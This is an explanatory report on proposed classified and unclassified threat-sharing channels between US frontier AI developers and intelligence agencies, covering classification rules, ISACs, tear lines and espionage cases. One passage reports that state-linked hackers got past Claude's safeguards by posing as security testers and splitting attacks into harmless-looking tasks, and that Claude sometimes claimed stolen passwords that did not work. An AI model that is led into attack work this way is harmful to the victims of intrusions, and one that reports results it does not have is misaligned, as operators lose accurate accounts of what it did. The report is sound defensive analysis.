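# Classified channels between US frontier AI developers and intelligence agencies

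## What a classified channel is and what has been proposed

A classified channel is a standing arrangement for AI company staff with security clearances to exchange classified information with US government officials, in person or over a secure network. The companies are frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The officials work in the intelligence community, the US agencies that collect and analyse intelligence, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and parts of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

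The case for a classified channel is that intelligence agencies and AI developers may each know about threats the other has missed. An agency that spies on a foreign hacking unit may learn that the unit is targeting a particular company's models. The company may notice foreign users using its models for hostile purposes before any agency does. Both are threat intelligence, meaning information about who is attacking, how and for what purpose. Since 2025, developers and policy writers have asked the government for secure ways to exchange this intelligence and for faster security clearances for company staff. President Trump partly met these requests in June 2026 with a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the NSA and other agencies to build threat-sharing partnerships with willing companies.

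### Why an agency cannot simply tell a company a secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the basic rules of US classification. An authorized official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it and it falls into one of several listed categories, such as military plans, foreign relations or intelligence sources and methods. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure would be likely to do to national security. The classification level depends on the expected harm, with Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

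Because of the condition about ownership, the classified information is the government's rather than the AI company's. A developer's own logs of a break-in or a suspicious customer are not classified, however alarming, so long as the company gathered them by itself. Privacy law and contracts may limit what it does with them, but secrecy law does not stop it from showing them to a rival firm or the FBI.

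The secrecy usually protects the way the government learned something. Suppose the NSA has gained access to a hacking unit's email and learns that the unit plans to break into an AI company through one of the company's engineers. If the NSA warns the engineer and she suddenly changes all her passwords, the unit may realize that someone is reading its email, and the agency would lose its access. Intelligence from especially delicate sources therefore carries a restriction beyond its classification level. The government calls such material sensitive compartmented information, and people may read or discuss it only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that an agency has approved for the purpose.

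A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible up to a stated level (a security clearance), they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. Need to know is decided separately for each secret. Even when someone has a Top Secret clearance, the official who holds a Top Secret file must judge that the person's task requires the file before sharing it.

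These rules obstruct the warning about the engineer at every step. The company's head of security needs a clearance at the right level before the NSA can talk to her. She has to hear the warning in a SCIF, which her company may well not have. She cannot take notes back to an ordinary office, because a company may store classified material only if it holds a facility clearance, the matching approval for firms. Back at work, she cannot tell the uncleared staff who run the network what to look for, or explain to an uncleared chief executive why she wants to rebuild one system this week. Telling them could be a crime. The executive order's emergency exception covers imminent threats to life and the defence of the homeland, and the attempted theft of a company's model would not obviously qualify.

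*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes two ways around the difficulty. The government can grant security clearances to vetted staff at the companies, or it can write a tear line, a version of the classified report that gives the signs of the threat but leaves out the source. According to the study, clearances allow deeper collaboration but limit who inside the company may hear the result, and they require access to a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information. Google already handles classified data, while newer developers may lack the infrastructure for it.

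### The institution that the proposals copy

Proposals for AI are mostly modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which firms in one sector share threat information with each other and the government. In a 1998 directive, President Clinton encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks, power companies and telephone networks, to set up these centres. An ISAC is typically a non-profit organisation funded by its members. For example, a bank that finds new malicious software on its machines reports it to the centre. Analysts there remove the bank's name, add what they know and send the report to the other members, usually with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a colour code for how widely recipients may share it. Government agencies also send the centre their own warnings and receive reports in return.

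Most of this traffic is unclassified. Some ISACs keep cleared staff who attend government briefings, but an ISAC is useful because it reaches many firms quickly, which secrecy makes harder. An ISAC is therefore a fairly good model for an open exchange among AI developers, but a much weaker one for a secret exchange between an intelligence agency and a handful of cleared people. Anyone who proposes both under the name of an ISAC still has to design the secret exchange from scratch.

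### Anthropic's request of March 2025

The best-known proposal came out of a public consultation. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on a planned national AI strategy, the AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March with a submission that covered topics from chip exports to electricity, including the security of AI companies. It argued that frontier models are attractive targets for theft, especially to countries that US export controls have cut off from the computing power needed to train them, and that a single successful theft could undo much of what the controls achieve.

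Eight recommendations followed, and half of them involve the intelligence agencies.

- **Channels.** The government should set up "classified and unclassified communication channels" between frontier developers and the intelligence community, similar to ISACs. The content would run in both directions. It would include ordinary cyber threat intelligence and also observations, by industry or by government, of malicious use of models, especially by foreign actors.
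- **Joint monitoring.** AI companies and intelligence agencies should work together systematically to monitor what adversaries can do. This was to include the Five Eyes partners, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.
- **Collection.** Agencies should make the development of AI by adversaries a top priority for collection and analysis, to give strategic warning and to support export controls.
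- **Clearances.** The government should speed up security clearances for people in the industry, "to aid collaboration".

The other four called for security standards for the computer clusters that train and run models, standards for hardware that keeps data encrypted while in use, incentives through government purchasing, and a study of how to secure highly autonomous models.

The requests for channels and for joint monitoring appear together but serve different purposes. A channel for threat intelligence helps a company defend itself, while joint monitoring helps the government judge how good foreign AI is, with the company's engineers acting more like outside analysts for the agencies. Joint monitoring also involves four foreign governments, which have their own secrecy rules. Someone could reasonably favour the threat intelligence channel and have doubts about joint monitoring.

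The submission settles very little beyond the general idea. Anthropic did not say which agency should run the channels, how many people would need clearances or at what level, what companies would have to leave out of their reports on users, or who would oversee the arrangement. These omissions are understandable in a consultation response that covers so many topics. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It wants to sell to the government and supports export controls against its Chinese competitors, so it stands to gain from most of the items on the list.

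In the public summary of its proposal on its website, Anthropic mentioned "classified communication channels between AI labs and intelligence agencies" and faster clearances, but left out the unclassified channels, the reports on misuse and the Five Eyes. Omitting the unclassified channels matters because they, unlike the classified ones, could reach most of a company's engineers.

### What others asked for

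OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership under the Department of Commerce that would give AI companies a "single, efficient 'front door' to the federal government", according to the comparison of submissions by Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Commerce would coordinate expertise from the national security agencies. OpenAI suggested rebuilding the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce office that tested models, to fill this role. The administration later renamed that office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's plan would put companies in direct contact with intelligence agencies, whereas OpenAI's would put a civilian department between them. The passage that Just Security quotes does not specify whether classified material would pass through the partnership.

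Google and two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also wanted AI companies and the intelligence community to work together. According to Just Security, they aimed to evaluate and reduce particular dangers, including espionage and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is closer to joint testing than to a standing exchange of warnings. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, instead asked for an independent outside body to monitor how the national security and intelligence agencies use AI.

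The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, agreed with Anthropic that AI companies spend too little on security. IFP (2025) argued that this is because the companies are racing each other, and one that paid for protection against China's best state hackers would risk falling behind. IFP wanted the government to offer quick permits and help with energy for new data centres, and to demand security commitments in return. It also wanted officials to help companies with security design, personnel screening and penetration testing (hired or official hackers trying to break in), and the Defense Department to build a pilot data centre with unusually high security. A government team that evaluates models would bring together information from the companies and the intelligence community. IFP did not ask for a classified channel or clearances, and it did not propose sending secret warnings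 back to the companies.

IFP later published an essay that does make the request, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The title refers to the top level of a RAND scale for AI security, which is meant to withstand the most capable nation states. Most of the essay is about hardware, software, staff and buildings, but its last recommendation is for the intelligence community to set up dedicated collection, analysis and sharing on state threats to AI systems. Agencies would send companies regular reports and emergency ones on plans to steal, modify or sabotage models, and key industry staff would get faster clearances so that they could receive classified information. Nevo says more than Anthropic did about what the government would produce, but he doesn't specify what companies would owe in return, saying only that information should flow between companies, government and important third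 parties.

The RAND study by Mitch and colleagues is the longest and most skeptical treatment of the matter. It recommends that the government name one agency as the companies' main contact, open streamlined channels for classified intelligence through clearances or tear lines, raise the priority of collection on threats to AI developers, and make clear that the legal protections for firms that share cyber threat information also cover AI companies. But it recommends starting with a conversation in which the companies say what they need and the government says what it can provide. Interviewees complained that government information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that there are too many agencies to deal with. The study also warns that more information can do harm if it buries the one report that would have helped stop an attack.

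The study compares four ways to improve security at AI companies. Voluntary collaboration, which includes intelligence-sharing, ranks last for the security it achieves, behind binding government standards, conditions on federal purchasing and an industry certificate, though it burdens companies least. So the most careful of these proposals presents a classified channel as a modest supplement, and a policymaker who thinks theft of a frontier model would be a catastrophe should not expect briefings alone to prevent it.

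Mitch and colleagues thank Nevo for strategic direction on the RAND study's scope and methods, so Nevo and the study are not two independent endorsements.

A broader proposal appeared in August 2026. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a report urging the government to give AI the same official status as power or banking. Under the proposal, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber agency in the Department of Homeland Security, would take the lead in protecting models and data centres.

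### What the 2024 memorandum had already ordered

President Biden had addressed the problem five months before Anthropic's request, in the Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), dated 24 October. He made it US policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence threats and to give "appropriate Government assistance" to bodies outside government where necessary. White House staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, had 90 days to recommend changes to the nation's intelligence priorities to help agencies spot such threats. The Director's office had 180 days to list the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could most plausibly disrupt or compromise.

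The White House described this more strongly in its public fact sheet, where it said that the memorandum directs agencies to provide AI developers with "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information" to keep their inventions secure (Biden-Harris Administration, 2024). Counterintelligence information here means information about what foreign spies are doing, so on paper this is the government's half of the exchange that Anthropic later requested. The memorandum's published section on foreign intelligence threats has no sentence that direct. The order may be in the memorandum's classified annex, which the public cannot read.

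The published text is more specific about other kinds of information. The AI Safety Institute was to give developers feedback on the risks it found in testing their models, and to be the main point of contact when any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety. Several agencies, including the NSA and FBI, were to publish unclassified guidance on known weaknesses and threats where appropriate. The memorandum also mentions expedited security clearances, but only for hiring AI experts into government. This does not meet the industry's request, because it does not cover staff who stay at their companies.

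### The AI-ISAC in the Action Plan

The consultation of early 2025 led to the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the Trump administration released on 23 July. The plan recommends creating an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information and intelligence about threats to AI security across US critical infrastructure sectors. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the center, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy.

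The recommendation resembles Anthropic's proposal, but it is aimed at a wider audience and has a different emphasis. It appears in a passage on the cyber defence of critical infrastructure, whose operators may face AI-assisted attacks or rely on AI systems that attackers can manipulate. A water company worried about such attacks would be a natural member. The text does not mention classified material, clearances or a direct channel from the intelligence agencies to AI developers.

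A separate recommendation, on protecting American AI innovations, comes closer. It calls for the Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and suitable members of the intelligence community to collaborate with leading AI developers so that companies can protect themselves against hackers, insiders and other threats. These are the right parties and the right danger, but the plan doesn't specify how they should collaborate, and secret briefings would be only one possibility. The plan also calls for agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, which matches Anthropic's third request fairly well, although the bodies it lists for that work are all in government.

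Progress on the AI-ISAC was slow. Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that a draft memo on setting it up was circulating among the agencies and that there was no timeline, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. He said the government wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel the need to build a parallel group later. The centre would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to share information about threats and to brief the government, which could then warn other businesses. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) later reported, in November, that CISA had no place on that task force and that experts thought its absence could hamper work with infrastructure operators.

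IT-ISAC, the centre for the information technology sector, argues that existing ISACs should be used instead of a new one in its response to the plan, *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. IT-ISAC has an interest in the answer, but Mitch and colleagues, who do not, lean in a similar direction. They would support a new centre only if AI developers showed strong demand for it, and suggest that it could begin as a special interest group inside IT-ISAC. The argument for a separate body is that frontier developers face problems that most software firms do not, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

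### Sharing threats, selling models and testing models

In public discussion, a classified channel is often confused with two other kinds of dealings between AI companies and the national security agencies. All three involve the same companies and may require clearances, but they differ in what one side gives the other.

| Arrangement | What changes hands | What the recipient does with it |
|---|---|---|
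| Channel for threat information | Warnings about attackers from the government; reports of attacks and misuse from companies | The company defends itself; agencies track the attacker |
| Sale of models for classified networks | A working model and technical support, for payment | Officials use the model in their own secret work |
| Government testing | Access to a model, often before its release; findings in return | The developer adds safeguards or changes its release plans; officials learn what the model can do |

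Anthropic's submission treats the channel, testing and sales to the government separately. It lists the channel among the measures for security at the companies. Testing has its own section, which includes a request for classified computing facilities to do it in. Sales come under government procurement, where the company urged the Defense Department and the intelligence community to buy and adopt AI faster. The Action Plan's call for agencies to adopt classified computing environments for AI likewise concerns the government's use of models and would not provide warnings to developers.

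The need-to-know requirement keeps the arrangements legally distinct even when the same person takes part in more than one. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who maintains her company's model on a military network has a need to know about that network, but her clearance does not entitle her to hear about a foreign plot against her employer. The officials who buy the model may not know about the plot either. A company can therefore have many cleared employees without having a classified channel to the intelligence agencies.

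Testing is harder to separate from threat sharing because some of the same offices do both. The 2024 memorandum gave unclassified testing to the AI Safety Institute and nuclear and radiological testing to the Department of Energy. It told the NSA to develop, within 120 days, classified tests of how far models could speed up offensive cyber operations. The NSA was to do this through its AI Security Center, which also shares threat intelligence with industry partners, according to Mitch and colleagues. But the information differs. A test result describes the model, such as its ability to find a class of flaw, and calls for a change to the model or its release. Developers would respond to a threat report, which describes an attacker such as a unit trying to break in, by changing their security.

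Gold Eagle, the newest institution in the field, adds a fourth kind of exchange. The White House announced it in July 2026 as a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon. In *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, Gold (2026) reports for CNN that AI companies, cybersecurity firms and infrastructure operators are to use it to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and get them fixed in order of importance. AI models have made such flaws much quicker to find. The executive order behind Gold Eagle also provides for government review of advanced models up to 30 days before companies release them to other trusted partners, which counts as testing. A classified channel would carry information about which foreign intelligence service plans to exploit a flaw, which the clearinghouse can work without.

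## What each side knows that the other needs

The argument for a classified channel has four premises, and evidence could in principle support or refute each of them.

1. US intelligence agencies know things about threats to frontier AI developers that the developers cannot find out for themselves.
2. Developers know things about hostile states that the agencies cannot find out for themselves.
3. Each side would act differently, and better, if the other shared what it knows.
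4. Enough of the useful information has to stay secret that an unclassified exchange would not do.

A developer's own records are not classified, so only what the agencies know can make a classified channel necessary. If the agencies could publish everything useful in a public bulletin, nobody at the companies would need a clearance.

A proper test of whether the agencies' intelligence would have helped the companies would compare the warnings agencies could have given with what the companies already knew and did. Neither side has published the records needed for this comparison. In the handful of public cases, most of them from late 2026, the answer depends on the kind of threat.

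### Theft of model weights

An agency that has penetrated a foreign intelligence service may know which company's model weights the service is trying to copy and how it is trying to get in, such as through a flaw in a supplier's software or a stolen password. The company knows where it keeps copies of the weights, who has opened them and how much data has left its network. If the agency named a supplier that the service had broken into, the company could cut that supplier off the same day instead of searching everything. If the company reported an odd overnight transfer, the agency might recognise the server at the other end and warn other developers.

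Such a warning could matter a great deal if, as Anthropic argued in its March 2025 submission, the theft of a single model could undo much of what export controls achieve. Frontier models are trained on the chips that the controls keep from China, so someone who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without needing those chips to train it.

Anthropic's argument is probably a little too strong. A thief would still need chips to run the model for many users and more chips to train its successor, so the controls would still have some effect. But Anthropic noted in the same submission that the H20, a chip US companies could then still sell to China, was very good at running models, though less good at training them. A thief with enough H20s could put a stolen model to use at once. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next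 hurdle* (2024) that someone who steals a chip maker's secrets still has to build the hardware, while a thief can use stolen AI code quickly.

Algorithmic secrets are a target as well as weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that some are worth $100 million and consist of a few lines of code, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. He called more government help "very important" without specifying what kind. An employee could memorize a few lines of code, and network monitoring would not detect it.

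High stakes make a warning valuable, but they don't show that an agency has one to give. The public figures on attacks are too broad to settle whether one does. Lagonsin (2026), in *China-linked hackers target tech firms for AI secrets*, reported that CrowdStrike, a commercial cybersecurity firm, attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to groups linked to China. That figure covers the whole technology sector, so it doesn't show how often hackers have targeted a frontier model's weights. In the cases described below, neither companies nor prosecutors have reported that anyone stole such weights.

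### Spies and employees under pressure

Nevo lists five ways to get into an AI company through people: bribery, extortion, getting a candidate hired, pressuring the organisation, and using access that the organisation itself approved. They are hard to detect because a recruited employee uses access she is supposed to have.

An American agency that reads a foreign intelligence service's messages may know which employee the service has recruited. The company sees what the employee downloads, which rooms she enters and what she searches for. If the agency shared its suspicion, the company could quietly reduce her access while the FBI investigated. If the company reported strange searches, the FBI could check whether she had been meeting a foreign intelligence officer.

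The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counted about 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 in which foreigners sought sensitive information or technology from companies and universities with security clearances. That was about 7% more than the year before. The figure comes from a New York Times investigation relayed by Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*. The count excludes attempts on organisations without clearances.

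The same investigation describes a woman who approached a Google AI engineer in a New York gym, claimed to come from a town near his, and met him again the next day near his hotel. He reported the encounters to Google's security team, which later told him she was very probably a spy. It is not public whether Google reached that conclusion alone or with the FBI's help.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI used AI to identify a suspect and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights,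 source code or customer data.

A prosecutor told the court that investigators later found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, including dozens from OpenAI meetings, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors say he made dozens of recordings over three weeks in September, including at least one of a meeting with a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times.

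The Alfozan case may not involve espionage. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations, and *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, though they also said his computer held trade-secret material. The judge who granted him bail said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody because of his Saudi ties, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

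Even if Alfozan was collecting for someone in Riyadh, an agency might not have been able to warn OpenAI. Prosecutors say that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. An agency reading the royal's messages might have seen these, but the ones prosecutors have described amount to a job offer, which is legal and common. Alfozan had also been a permanent resident since 2020, and US law restricts what agencies may collect and pass on about permanent residents much as it does for citizens.

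The more telling signs were inside OpenAI. Prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, one of the company's AI tools, about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. A secret tip might have led OpenAI to look at those queries sooner, but it could have found them without one. It is not publicly known whether any agency had a tip to give.

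The government also needed information from OpenAI. Around the time the recorder was in place, executives met government officials in the same room. If the officials had discussed anything sensitive, their agencies needed to hear about the recorder quickly, and after 30 September OpenAI was the one that could tell them. Doing so required a referral to the FBI, which nobody at OpenAI needed a clearance to make.

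Secret intelligence may also matter to Nvidia, whose chips most frontier developers use. For example, the US government could advise Nvidia's board on whether an executive's foreign contacts pose a risk to national security.

The suspicion about the woman came from US intelligence agencies, so a private warning might have let the company deal with the matter before newspapers reported it. But it isn't public whether anyone had warned Huang or the board, or whether the directors saw evidence for the reassurance they received or only the government's conclusion.

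Secret warnings about people are riskier than warnings about computers. A company can block a suspicious server on weak evidence with little harm, but an employee who loses her job over a classified report cannot see the evidence or answer it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Some Trump administration officials already call the employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability. If agencies passed on weak suspicions, companies might push out people who had done nothing wrong.

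### State hackers who use the models

When hackers use a commercial AI model, its developer can see their accounts and instructions, and often whom they are attacking. An intelligence agency tracking the same hackers may know which ministry they work for and what other tools they use, but it generally cannot see their conversations with the model unless the company provides the transcripts, within legal limits.

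The fullest public account of such a case is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). In mid-September, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into other organisations. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it.

The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences, and by dividing the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, mapping networks, finding flaws, writing code to exploit them, trying stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data by intelligence value. It also made things up, and sometimes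 claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Over ten days it traced the campaign, banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

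Secret intelligence might have shortened the campaign. If an agency had already been following the group and had given Anthropic the address of a server the group used, Anthropic could perhaps have found the accounts before the first break-in. Anthropic would not have needed to know how the agency got the address, so a tear line containing only the address might have been enough. Anthropic did not disclose when the campaign began, how it tied the accounts to the Chinese state or whether any agency helped, so outsiders cannot tell whether an agency had a warning to give or Anthropic had time to use it.

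The information Anthropic could give the agencies had a clearer use, and none of it was classified. Anthropic knew who the victims were. It also saw signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations, so investigators could look for those teams in the victims' networks. Because Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, an agency that heard from several developers could better tell whether the group was also using other models. To share such information, a developer needs a known government contact who answers quickly. Clearances become necessary when the agency wants to tell the developer what else it knows about the group.

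Anthropic published another account of misuse in September 2026, covering more than thirty numbered groups or operations. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the Iranian regime had used its models to track and target US Navy ships in the Middle East. An operation linked to China had used Claude to track Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and to try to recruit them as spies. The Navy would want to hear about the ship-tracking the day Anthropic discovers it, well before the next public report.

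### Rival states' progress in AI

Agencies may learn hidden facts about foreign AI, such as how many smuggled chips a Chinese company has or what a military project is for. Developers are good at interpreting such facts. An engineer who has trained a frontier model can judge whether a given number of chips could have produced a claimed result, and few intelligence analysts have that experience.

Developers can also test foreign models that anyone can download, without needing access to secrets. Anthropic tested R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the questions were plainly malicious. Developers may also notice when a rival distils their models, meaning that it trains its own model on their outputs. A public advisory addressed this practice in September 2026.

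With more help from engineers, the government could base export controls on better estimates. It is harder to say what a developer should do differently if it secretly learns that a Chinese rival is six months behind instead of twelve. The developer might improve its security, but it might also cut its safety testing short to stay ahead. It would also have commercially useful information that its American competitors lacked. Agencies therefore have good reason to consult a few cleared engineers about this kind of intelligence, but little reason to brief the companies on it.

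### What developers can find out for themselves

Developers already have considerable defences of their own. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence jobs in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Revelio Labs hiring data reported in CzechCrunch's *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence?*. OpenAI's hires rose from nine to 22. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, well above what the agencies offer.

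Some recruits are very senior. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, and that its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, the NSA's former cybersecurity director. The company has also recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices.

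Companies can also buy intelligence. CrowdStrike tracks more than 280 named attacker groups. *Strider, l'intelligence privata che usa l'IA contro le reti di Cina, Russia* (Bentivoglio, 2026) profiles Strider, which searches public information for relationships, corporate changes and collaborations. A developer could use such a service to check whether a job applicant or supplier has ties to a foreign state.

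Supporters of a channel can reply that none of this replaces secret collection. Former officers know how spies work, but they normally lose access to current secrets when they leave government. Strider works from public sources, and security firms depend largely on the attacker activity they observe. Neither has access to a foreign service's internal messages.

It is uncertain how often those messages contain something that a good security team would otherwise miss. OpenAI found the recorder without outside help, and Anthropic detected GTG-1002 the same way. These cases are weaker evidence against a channel than they appear, because a secret warning that arrived in time would probably leave no public trace, so the public mostly hears about attacks that companies caught themselves or that nobody stopped.

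Some former OpenAI employees think the company's problem lay elsewhere. Staff had warned its leaders and board about lax controls since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, and some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to a person familiar with the matter.

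If executives do not act on years of warnings from their own engineers, they may not act on one from the NSA either. Aernout Reijmer, a former head of security at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told Reuters that about 90% of companies ignore the risk of a spy befriending an executive because it sounds like a James Bond film. A report that names the attacker and the target could still persuade such companies more than a general complaint would.

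But the company would still have to pay for the response, and its incentives would not change. Nevo points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from an attack on its models. For example, if a foreign state hid a flaw in a model for use in wartime, the flaw would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime.

### What the agencies may not know

The agencies may also have little intelligence to pass on. Anthropic and Nevo have asked for more collection on foreign AI and on threats to developers, which would make less sense if the agencies already had plenty.

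Officials' public warnings to companies have been too general to tell security teams what to change. At Stanford University in 2023, the intelligence chiefs of the Five Eyes countries warned technology companies that authoritarian states were trying to steal their innovations. In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that private companies "need to be wary" of espionage.

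The Trump administration has also dismantled the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint Justice and Commerce team that worked on cases of strategic technology theft and had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024. The White House points instead to a 42% rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025.

Advocates could answer that public warnings are vague because the details are secret, and that agencies would collect more once companies told them what to look for. Both answers are plausible, but officials would issue the same vague warnings if they had nothing more to tell. The opening conversation between companies and government that the RAND study recommends would be an easy way to find out whether they do.

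### Who gains from closeness to government

A channel would benefit the developers that ask for it in ways that have little to do with security. Regular briefings would give their executives time with senior officials, some of whom may influence what the government buys and how it regulates AI. The executives might also learn things about the market that smaller rivals do not.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and investors may value a company more highly if they believe the state will protect it. The company wrote in its securities filing that people seeking jobs under false identities "have been" targeting it and that it expected more. Securities law penalises companies for misleading investors, which is a reason to believe such applicants exist. But it also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, so the filing is weak evidence of how serious the problem is.

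An interested party can still be right, and the largest developers would have access to the agencies even without an official channel. People such as Nakasone, Cohen and Luber presumably still have contacts there. A start-up without such people on its board or advisory council lacks that access. A formal channel with published admission rules could spread it more evenly, provided that the government admits small developers as well as large ones.

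## Choosing between a public warning and a secret briefing

An agency can give a warning in at least five forms, from a notice on a public website to regular meetings with cleared staff. The more open forms reach more defenders but also reveal more to the attacker. Agencies do not publish how long each form takes, so the speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Form | Who decides | How fast | Who can act on it | Cost in secrecy |
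|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisory or alert | The agencies that sign it | Days for a short alert, often months for a detailed joint advisory | Anyone | The attacker reads it too |
| TLP-restricted notice | The agency that issues it | Hours to days | Engineers at the firms that receive it | A leak would show attackers which signs defenders look for |
| Unclassified tear line | The agency that produced the secret report | Hours if the author writes it with the report, longer if someone asks for it afterwards | The company that receives it, including uncleared staff | The attacker may guess the source from what the company does next |
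| One-time briefing | The agency that holds the secret | Days | The few people in the room | People with little vetting learn a secret |
| Standing classified access | An agency clears the person; the official holding each secret judges need to know | Hours once it exists, months to set up | Cleared staff only | Small for each briefing, but it grows with the number of people |

Public notices vary in speed and detail. CISA's *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* distinguishes short alerts, for threats that need a rapid response, from advisories, which explain an attacker's methods at length. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) covered break-ins, some as recent as that month, that hackers had automated with AI agents. It named five of the hackers' tools, but much of its advice was standard, such as fixing known flaws quickly and keeping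 machines off the open internet.

According to CISA, an agency may label a notice TLP:CLEAR when it sees little or no foreseeable risk of misuse. Stricter labels narrow the audience. Recipients may share TLP:GREEN information within their professional community, and TLP:AMBER information within their own organisation and with clients who need it. TLP:RED information is only for the individuals who receive it. The labels are a convention among security professionals, so a company that ignores one may stop receiving notices, but its staff do not risk prison as they might for leaking a classified report.

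### Tear lines

Intelligence Community Directive 209, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2012, sets the rules for tear lines. A tear line should omit sources, methods and sensitive operational details, and be written for the broadest readership that law and policy allow. Executive Order 13526 similarly directs officials, where practicable, to put the classified part of a document in a separate addendum or to write a version at the lowest possible classification.

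Even the least sensitive version of a report may still be classified. A Top Secret report may have a Secret tear line, which helps a military unit with Secret computers but not an uncleared engineer at Anthropic. In Executive Order 13636 of 2013, President Obama told the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies produce timely unclassified reports of cyber threats that identify a specific target. He also ordered a process for getting those reports to the target. In principle, an AI company targeted by a foreign hacking unit should therefore be warned even if nobody there has a clearance. But the order also required agencies to protect their sources and methods, so an agency that cannot write an unclassified version without exposing them may not warn the company.

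Sometimes no version of a public warning is safe. If only three people know the date of a planned break-in, attackers who see that date in a warning will know that one of the three has talked or that someone is reading their messages.

### Telling people without clearances

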